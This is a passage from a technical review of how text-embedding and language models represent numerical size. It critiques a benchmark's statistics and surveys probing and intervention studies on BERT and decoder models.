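| One digit, times 1,000 | 8000 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| Percent sign | 8% | 52.9 | 64.7 | 59.7 |

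The decoder-based models' advantage comes almost entirely from short numbers, and they do no better than encoders on four-digit numbers. The advantage may also have little to do with architecture, because the decoder-based models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and the encoders have 23 to 125 million.

With 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Deng and colleagues tested every score against chance, and 14 of the 90 encoder scores were significantly better at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce four or five. Thirteen of those 14 came from two models, MPNet and a finance-tuned encoder. RoBERTa was never significantly better than guessing.

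Results were similar when the models ranked 100 answers instead of two. About 53% of the best model's top five answers were right.

### Is precision the problem?

Deng and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of significant figures rises, and compare this to the effort people need for long numbers. But 8, 80, 800 and 8000 all have one significant figure, and average accuracy still falls from 55.9% to 54.9%, 51.9% and 50.5%. Smaller relative differences can't explain the decline either, because multiplying every number by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

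Splitting numbers into pieces better explains some of the results, since long numbers and numbers with commas are more likely to be split. But it doesn't explain why 0.8 did better than 8. Spelling numbers out, which should avoid most of the splitting, raised average accuracy on numbers of up to four digits only from 52.3% to 53.2%, and by about half a percentage point for the encoders.

They also conclude that models interpret 8% and 0.08 differently. The average scores for these two formats are close, at 59.7% and 58.3%, although Fin-E5's scores are further apart, at 67.9% and 58.4%. A difference in accuracy between two versions of the test does not show that a model assigns 8% and 0.08 different values. Showing that would require comparing the two vectors directly.

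### "Above" and "below"

Eleven of the 13 models did better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. RoBERTa answered 60% of the "above" questions and 40% of the "below" questions correctly, and gte-Qwen2, a decoder-based model, answered 67% and 35% correctly. Deng and colleagues describe this as unequal reliability in numerical reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the models mostly ignore the condition and favour the larger number. The larger number is always right for "above" and always wrong for "below", so a model that picks it 60% of the time will score 60% and 40%, as RoBERTa did. For every model, the two scores add up to between 100% and 107%. Two encoders lean towards the smaller number instead. SimCSE-BERT, for example, scored 48% on "above" and 54% on "below".

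An encoder could represent size very well and still score near 50% on this test. Suppose it placed P/E ratios at even intervals along a line but took no account of the word "above". The answers 220 and 180 would both be 20 away from the question's 200, so the encoder could do no better than chance. To pass reliably, it has to place a question about values above 200 nearer to 220 than to 180, which requires combining the number with the condition.

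Other results fit this explanation. The models that Opitz and Michail tested were right 68% of the time when they only had to pick which of two lengths or weights was closer to a third one. *Investigating the Performance of Dense Retrievers for Queries with Numerical Conditions* (Fujimaki, 2025) tested search models on conditions such as "more than", "less than" and "around". The models could detect to some extent whether numbers were similar, but were poor at identifying which was larger.

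Fujimaki also shows that a search model can appear to use a number when it is partly using the words around it. One experiment used texts that gave the box-office revenue of films, then shuffled the revenues among the films. A model that used only the numbers should do equally well on both versions, but shuffling had a large effect. The models apparently drew on what they had learned about films such as *Avatar*. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem because their two answers have the same wording.

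### Do the other words hide the number?

Deng and colleagues argue that context weakens the signal from the number. In one test, they inserted the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and encoded each version with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a decoder-based model. Sentences with consecutive numbers had similarities close to 1, while similarities between bare numbers were lower and varied more. Deng and colleagues link this to the difficulty of capturing fine details and overall meaning in the same vector, which *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls the granularity dilemma.

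Two sentence vectors can be very similar and still encode different numbers. Suppose two bare numbers have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.80. If the words shared by the two sentences add a third coordinate of 10 to both vectors, the similarity rises to 0.998. The first two coordinates haven't changed, so a linear probe could recover the numbers just as well as before.

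A second test is more informative. Deng and colleagues reduced the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?" and the answers to "220" and "180". They report that models generally did better, but this is true only of the decoder-based ones:

| Model | Full sentences | Reduced context |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 51% | 48% |
| Finance-tuned encoder | 53% | 50% |
| SimCSE-BERT | 51% | 50% |
| MiniLM | 51% | 51% |
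| MPNet | 52% | 50% |
| gte-Qwen2 | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 54% | 57% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52% | 57% |

The other three decoder-based models improved by between one and three points. None of the encoders clearly improved, so context cannot be the main reason they failed this test. In the four-language experiment, by contrast, probes on encoders usually did better with bare number names than with sentences. That experiment trained a classifier to make the comparison, whereas this one uses only distance.

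### Training on finance and training on numbers

Fin-E5 is another test of whether training on financial text helps. In *FinMTEB*, Tang and Yang (2025) made it from e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a decoder-based model. They started with questions and answers checked by finance experts, and had language models guess who might use each text, invent a question for that person and write a relevant document. They then trained the model for only 100 steps to place each question near its document and away from similar but irrelevant documents.

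On Tang and Yang's own set of financial tasks, the average score rose from 0.648 to 0.677, with the largest gain in classification. On the number questions, Fin-E5 averaged 54.0% across the 18 formats, slightly below the original model's 54.8%. It did better than the original in five formats, worse in twelve and the same in one.

Deng and colleagues conclude that better knowledge of financial language does not necessarily make a model better at handling numbers. The result supports this but is not surprising, because the irrelevant documents in Fin-E5's training differed from the relevant ones in meaning, not just in a number, so the model rarely had to tell 220 from 180.

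They also tested whether models do better on common numbers, using the length of each number's input vector as a stand-in for its frequency. This evidence is weak because they took shorter vectors as a sign of common numbers in the 2025 preprint, but longer ones in the published version. The discrepancy matters little for the encoders, whose accuracy on the two groups differed by only about a point.

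Training aimed directly at numerical conditions has had more success. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) uses ColBERT, a search model built on BERT that keeps a separate vector for every token. To score a document, ColBERT finds the document token most similar to each query token and adds up these similarities. The number keeps its own vector, but it contributes only one or two terms to the sum, so good matches for the other words can outweigh it.

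Fujimaki and Kato made two main changes. They multiplied the vectors of number tokens in the query by a learned factor, so that important numbers would count for more. They also added a training objective that pulls the query's number towards documents that match it and away from those that don't.

Almasian, Bruseva and Gertz (2024) tested the new version of ColBERT on FinQuant, a collection of about 306,000 sentences from news articles and 420 queries that they introduced in *Numbers Matter!* Their measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant sentences appear near the top of the first ten results. ColBERT scored 0.30 without training on such queries and 0.50 after ordinary fine-tuning, while the new version scored 0.59.

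Part of the gain may come from units rather than size. The new objective worked at least as well when a "match" required only the same units (0.592) as when it required only a value that met the condition (0.580). The main training objective still rewarded the model for satisfying the whole condition, so this result doesn't show that the model doesn't use values. The model also still did worse on "less than" queries than a system that extracts the numbers and compares them separately.

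### A score that should not exceed 1

The final experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the number is still in the sentence's vector. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the answer vectors to predict the number in each answer and tested it on the other 30%. They report adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98, treat higher values as better, and conclude that numbers are easier to recover from encoders.

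Ordinary R² cannot exceed 1, which means perfect prediction. Adjusted R² normally lowers the score to allow for the number of inputs a model uses, because extra inputs let it fit its training data better even if they are useless:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of items and p is the number of inputs, which are the coordinates of the vector. The formula makes sense only if n is larger than p + 1. If there are at least as many coordinates as items, n − p − 1 is negative, and the adjustment is added to 1 instead of subtracted from it. A perfect probe then scores 1, and the score rises above 1 as the probe gets worse.

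The test set probably had 300 items, 30% of 1,000 answers. If Deng and colleagues had used both answers to every question, it would have had 600, but MiniLM's vectors have only 384 coordinates, so its score could not then have exceeded 1. For RoBERTa, with 768 coordinates, the formula gives:

1.25 = 1 + (1 − R²) × 299 / 469

So 1 − R² is 0.25 × 469 / 299 = 0.39, and R² is about 0.61. The table shows the same calculation for all the models, and the adjusted score a probe would get by always guessing the average.

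| Model | Coordinates | Reported adjusted R² | Adjusted R² for guessing the average | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 768 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| Finance-tuned encoder | 768 | 1.99 | 1.64 | −0.55 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 768 | 1.13 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 4.98 | 4.52 | −0.13 |
| MPNet | 768 | 1.15 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 4,096 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
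| Four other decoder-based models and Fin-E5 | 4,096 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.88 |

MiniLM, which appears best in the original table, is therefore worse than guessing the average. The implied R² values for the largest vectors are imprecise because the scores are reported to only two decimal places. A score of 1.01 could correspond to any R² from about 0.81 to 0.94.

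The error remains in the version published in March 2026. Its table has the same values as the preprint's, and the caption still says that higher values mean more accurate predictions.

### Are encoders easier to probe?

With the corrected scores, the average implied R² is about 0.30 for the five encoders and 0.82 for the six decoder-based models, so encoders are not easier to probe as claimed. The decoder-based models now do better on both the probe and the questions, which removes the contrast that led Deng and colleagues to question probing. A weaker version of their point still holds, because SimCSE-BERT has an R² of about 0.80 but answered only 51% of the original questions correctly.

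The opposite claim, that decoder-based models are easier to probe, is also uncertain. The probe had 700 training answers, and most of the encoders produce vectors with 768 coordinates. Ordinary linear regression is especially unstable when it has about as many weights as training examples, because it can fit those examples only with large weights that work badly on new examples. With 4,096 coordinates, many different sets of weights fit the training answers, and standard methods choose one with small weights. The encoders may therefore have done worse because of the size of their vectors. A fairer comparison would reduce all the vectors to the same number of coordinates, penalize large weights and report ordinary R² on the test answers.

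The probe may also have learned from the other words. The questions come in pairs, such as P/E ratios above 200 and below 200, and the answers to both are likely to have similar wording and numbers close to 200. If one answer was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could make a good guess at the number from the wording alone. Deng and colleagues do not mention keeping such pairs in the same set. Removing the numbers from the answers and measuring R² again would be a simple check.

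This problem doesn't arise with bare numbers, which Davies and colleagues could recover accurately with linear models. Yet for decimals between 0 and 1, the direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for only 3% to 29% of their total variation. The distance between two such vectors therefore depends mostly on other directions, which helps explain how a value can be easy to decode but have little influence on a search.

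## What does a probe's success or failure prove?

A failed probe shows only that one kind of probe could not recover a property from one set of vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the property in some form, but the model may not use it. Both limits affect the findings on BERT, because most of the negative results come from a few simple probes, and most of the positive results lack a test of whether the model uses the property.

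### Four probes on the same vectors

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* compared four probes on the input embeddings (the vectors a model looks up before its first layer) of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2. The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters, and each has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999.

| Probe | Formula | What it assumes |
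|---|---|---|
| Linear | value = a · x + b | The value rises steadily along one direction |
| Logarithmic | value = e^(a · x + b) − 1 | The logarithm rises steadily along one direction |
| Binary | score of i = (W₂ bᵢ) · (W₁ x) | The vector reflects the number's binary digits |
| Sinusoidal | score of i = (W₂ sᵢ) · (W₁ x) | The vector reflects waves of different lengths |

x is the embedding, and a, b, W₁ and W₂ are learned in training. The first two probes return a value, which the researchers rounded to the nearest whole number. The other two score every candidate i from 0 to 999 and choose the one with the highest score. In the sinusoidal probe, sᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at different frequencies. W₁ compresses the embedding to 100 coordinates, W₂ converts sᵢ into the same 100 coordinates, and the score measures how well the two match. Because every number has its own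 sᵢ, the probe can recognise numbers that were not in its training data.

Waves can record a number precisely even if the vector is noisy. Suppose a vector stores 437 as the positions of two dials. One dial turns once every 1,000 numbers, and a slightly inaccurate reading puts the number between 433 and 441. The other turns once every 10 numbers and points to 7, so the number must be 437. A linear probe can't make much use of the second dial, because it reads the same for 7, 17 and 27.

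The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the other 19. The sinusoidal probe was consistently more accurate than the linear, logarithmic and binary ones, and almost perfect on most models. On the smallest Llama 3 model, it was wrong only for 0, 4, 977 and 999. The probe got nothing right when the researchers gave it random vectors or shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so it could not have produced the answers without information from the embeddings.

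This finding is compatible with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), although they argue that the two conflict. The 2024 paper found that linear probes could recover approximate values from decoders, whereas accuracy here means naming the exact number. In the 2019 experiment, the three-layer probe on BERT had an R² of 0.99 but a typical error of 29 for numbers up to 999. If its errors followed a bell curve, it would name the exact number only about 1% of the time.

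The sinusoidal probe can fail too. It did badly on the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must represent the numbers in some other way.

### What this implies for BERT

None of these models was an encoder, so the results weaken the evidence that BERT's vectors lack precise values but don show that the vectors contain them. The older probes recovered rough size but had trouble with close numbers, as we would expect if they could use a slow wave but not the fast ones. A three-layer network could in principle learn to use fast waves, but it would have to learn this from a few hundred training numbers.

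There are also reasons to doubt that BERT has such a pattern. It splits many three-digit numbers into pieces, so it has no single input embedding for them. The pattern also depends on training. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a probe for the last digit was 84% accurate on the embeddings of a transformer trained to add nine-digit numbers. Accuracy was only 11%, about the same as guessing, when the transformer was trained to add three-digit numbers. The 2019 probes also did much better with some other vectors than with BERT's, so BERT's were at least harder to decode.

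The obvious next step is to run a sinusoidal probe on BERT's output vectors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* did this for six decoders, with numbers in ordinary sentences, and offers some guidance:

- Layer: accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and nearly all the results below 80% came from a model's first or last layer. Guo and colleagues took BERT's vectors only from the last layer, which may partly explain their weak ordering scores.
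- Training text: probes trained on artificial maths prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, whereas probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.
- Split numbers: in a small Llama model, the vector of a number's last token also contained the token before it, which a sinusoidal probe recovered 99% of the time. A general-purpose tool for interpreting vectors managed only about 50%. So BERT's vector for "##9" in "799" might also contain the "79", even if a simple probe fails to find it.

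### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's vectors to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave each distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict those labels. The vectors can't contain the random labels, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

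| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have memorized most of its answers. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

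*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's label and guessing for unknown words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the vectors, which penalizes probes that need much effort to reach high accuracy.

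A control task matters more for the comparison task of Johnson and colleagues, which tested models on the same numbers used in training, than for the 2019 probes, which were tested only on unseen numbers. A suitable control would give each of the 1,000 number names a random rank and train the same model to pick the higher-ranked of two names. This would be most informative for the fine-tuned encoders. If they also reached 99% on random ranks, their success on real numbers would be weak evidence that they represent size.

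### Digits or size?

High selectivity is not enough to show that a model represents the size of numbers, although a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says it indicates that a representation really encodes the property in question. A probe that gets a number's value from its spelling will pass the real task and fail a control task with random values, because those values have no connection with the number's digits. Shuffled values, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) used as a control for its number probes, have the same problem. Comparing a model with an untrained version of itself, as discussed earlier, is a better test of what training has added.

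Even if a model learned to record a number's digits through training, that is also different from representing the number's size directly. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this in two decoders, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They arranged the ten digits evenly around a circle and trained a separate linear probe for each place in the number (ones, tens and so on) to predict its digit's position on the circle. Together, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When they instead arranged all 2,000 numbers around one circle, the probe found the right number less than 1% of the time.

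This fits the success of the sinusoidal probe, since a circle for the last digit is the same as a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. But it doesn't settle whether the models also represent size directly. One very long circle is a poor test of that, because the probe must distinguish 2,000 positions that are very close together.

The models' mistakes are more revealing. Levy and Geva asked Llama to compare pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit. If it relied on size alone, 121 and 122 should be much harder to compare than 121 and 221. But its accuracy was 94% when the last digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. When it added several numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. Both results suggest that Llama relies heavily on digits for these tasks. Nobody appears to have analysed BERT's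 errors in this way. However, its trouble with close numbers on the largest-of-five task suggests that its probe, at least, could not recover every digit reliably.

### When a probe beats the model's own answer

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* gives the clearest example of a model not using the information it has about size. The researchers asked seven decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They also trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the vector of the question's last token. The table gives accuracy in percent.

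| Model | Classifier | Model's own answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
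| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so the numbers themselves did not cause the errors.

The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which was trained on this task, whereas the models were given a single example in the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral nearly always answered with the second number, so their scores of about 50% reflect a failure to follow the question as much as a failure to use size. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average gap between the classifier and the models' answers shrank from 39 points to 5. The experiment shows that a model can have information available without using it, but not that the model is unable to use it.

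The classifier probably did more than subtract one stored value from another. When the researchers compared the values that a regression probe predicted for the two numbers, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. The classifier did much better on close numbers in four of the seven models. This suggests that those models had made the comparison by the end of the question, even though their answers didn't reflect it.

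For the last column of the table, the researchers fine-tuned each model to minimize its usual error plus 0.02 times the classifier's error, which rewarded the model for making the comparison easy to decode. Average accuracy was 3.22 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. About half of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Adding the error of the probe mentioned earlier, which predicts values, did not help.

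The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. However, the classifier's error gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger, so the gain could come from extra training on the task. They acknowledge that they did not directly change a trained model's vectors to see how its answers changed.

### Removing singular and plural from BERT

The best examples of such an intervention on BERT concern grammatical number (whether a word is singular or plural), not the size of numerals. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) starts with a task that requires this information. In "The boy that holds the keys __ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", because "boy" is singular.

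Lasri and colleagues then removed the information from BERT's vectors in three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe to distinguish singular from plural. Its weights define a direction in the vector space.
2. They deleted the part of each vector that lies along this direction and left the rest unchanged. If the vector is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).
3. They trained a new probe on the changed vectors and repeated the process until no linear probe could tell singular from plural.

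BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb fell, and it fell most where the deletion had removed the most information from later layers. Random directions were also deleted as a control, to check that the drop did not come merely from changing the vectors.

They also found that BERT encodes singular and plural differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verb directions from the vector of "boy" did no harm, and neither did deleting the noun directions from the vector of the verb. The size of numbers could also be encoded differently for digits and number words, which form separate clusters in ALBERT, so deleting the size of "7" might leave the size of "seven" intact.

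Deletion can show that a model needs some information, but reversing the information allows a more specific prediction. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to make BERT treat singular subjects as plural and vice versa. They subtracted a multiple of the part of the vector that encodes grammatical number:

new vector = h − α (λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

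Here h is the original vector, the b's are the directions that the probes found, and the λ's are the vector's coordinates along them. With α = 1, the formula deletes the information along those directions. With α = 2, it reflects the vector, so (3, 4) in the example above becomes (−3, 4).

BERT chose the right verb form 91.7% of the time before Hao and Linzen changed all the vectors in its eighth layer, and 15.4% of the time afterwards. Random damage would push accuracy towards 50%, so a drop this far below 50% is strong evidence that BERT uses the encoding. They got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

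Setting α = 5 and changing eight directions had the largest effects. This pushes the vectors well beyond a mirror image and could have disrupted other information. But when Hao and Linzen made the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Its predictions were far worse when they changed eight random directions instead.

### Why a failed intervention proves little

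In layers 10 to 12, the same method had no effect when Hao and Linzen searched for the directions in the subject's vectors. When they then searched at the position of the missing verb, an intervention in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. They conclude that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding of grammatical number, because the search may have missed the right one.

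A probe can also decode information from layers where changing that information doesn't have the expected effect on the model's output. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) found that a probe could tell from any layer of BERT-base whether a word was inside a relative clause, such as "that holds the keys". But changing this information affected BERT's choice of verb in the expected way only in the middle layers. A high probe score in one layer therefore doesn't reliably show where, or whether, a model uses a number's size.

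### Changing the size of a number

Researchers have carried out several interventions on numbers in decoders. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* identified the direction in which the predicted answer to a calculation increased, and pushed the model's vectors along it. The output changed as expected in up to 73% of 1,000 tests. This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but it concerns a result the model is about to write, not the size of a number it has received.

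Levy and Geva gave Llama expressions such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the two coordinates that encoded the tens digit, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close in about half of all cases. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. Llama therefore uses these digit encodings, although the low rate of exact successes suggests that it also encodes the number in other forms.

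*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports a smaller experiment with the four numbers that its probe had misread. After the researchers adjusted these numbers' embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The follow-up on universal representations pushed vectors towards the pattern for the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers evidently respond to the pattern, but the researchers had to supply the correct answer.

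The closest experiments on encoders are by Zhang and colleagues and by Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick. Both changed the numbers in the input rather than the vectors inside a trained model, so they altered more than the numbers' size.

A direct test on BERT could use sentences such as "Tom has 71 coins and Ann has 710, so Tom has __ coins than Ann." BERT should prefer "fewer" to "more". If it reliably chooses the right word, even when the names and numbers change places, experimenters could find the directions that encode size and gradually move the vectors for 71 past those for 710. The probability of "more" should then rise steadily, while BERT's predictions for words unrelated to size should not change. Equally large changes in random directions should not steadily raise the probability of "more".

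This would be harder than the experiments on singular and plural. BERT may not do the task well enough for there to be anything to disrupt. A number such as 799 is also split into two tokens, so experimenters would have to change both vectors. If BERT encodes numbers in waves, shifting them along one straight direction would change their rough size but not the fast waves, so a weak effect would not show that BERT ignores size.
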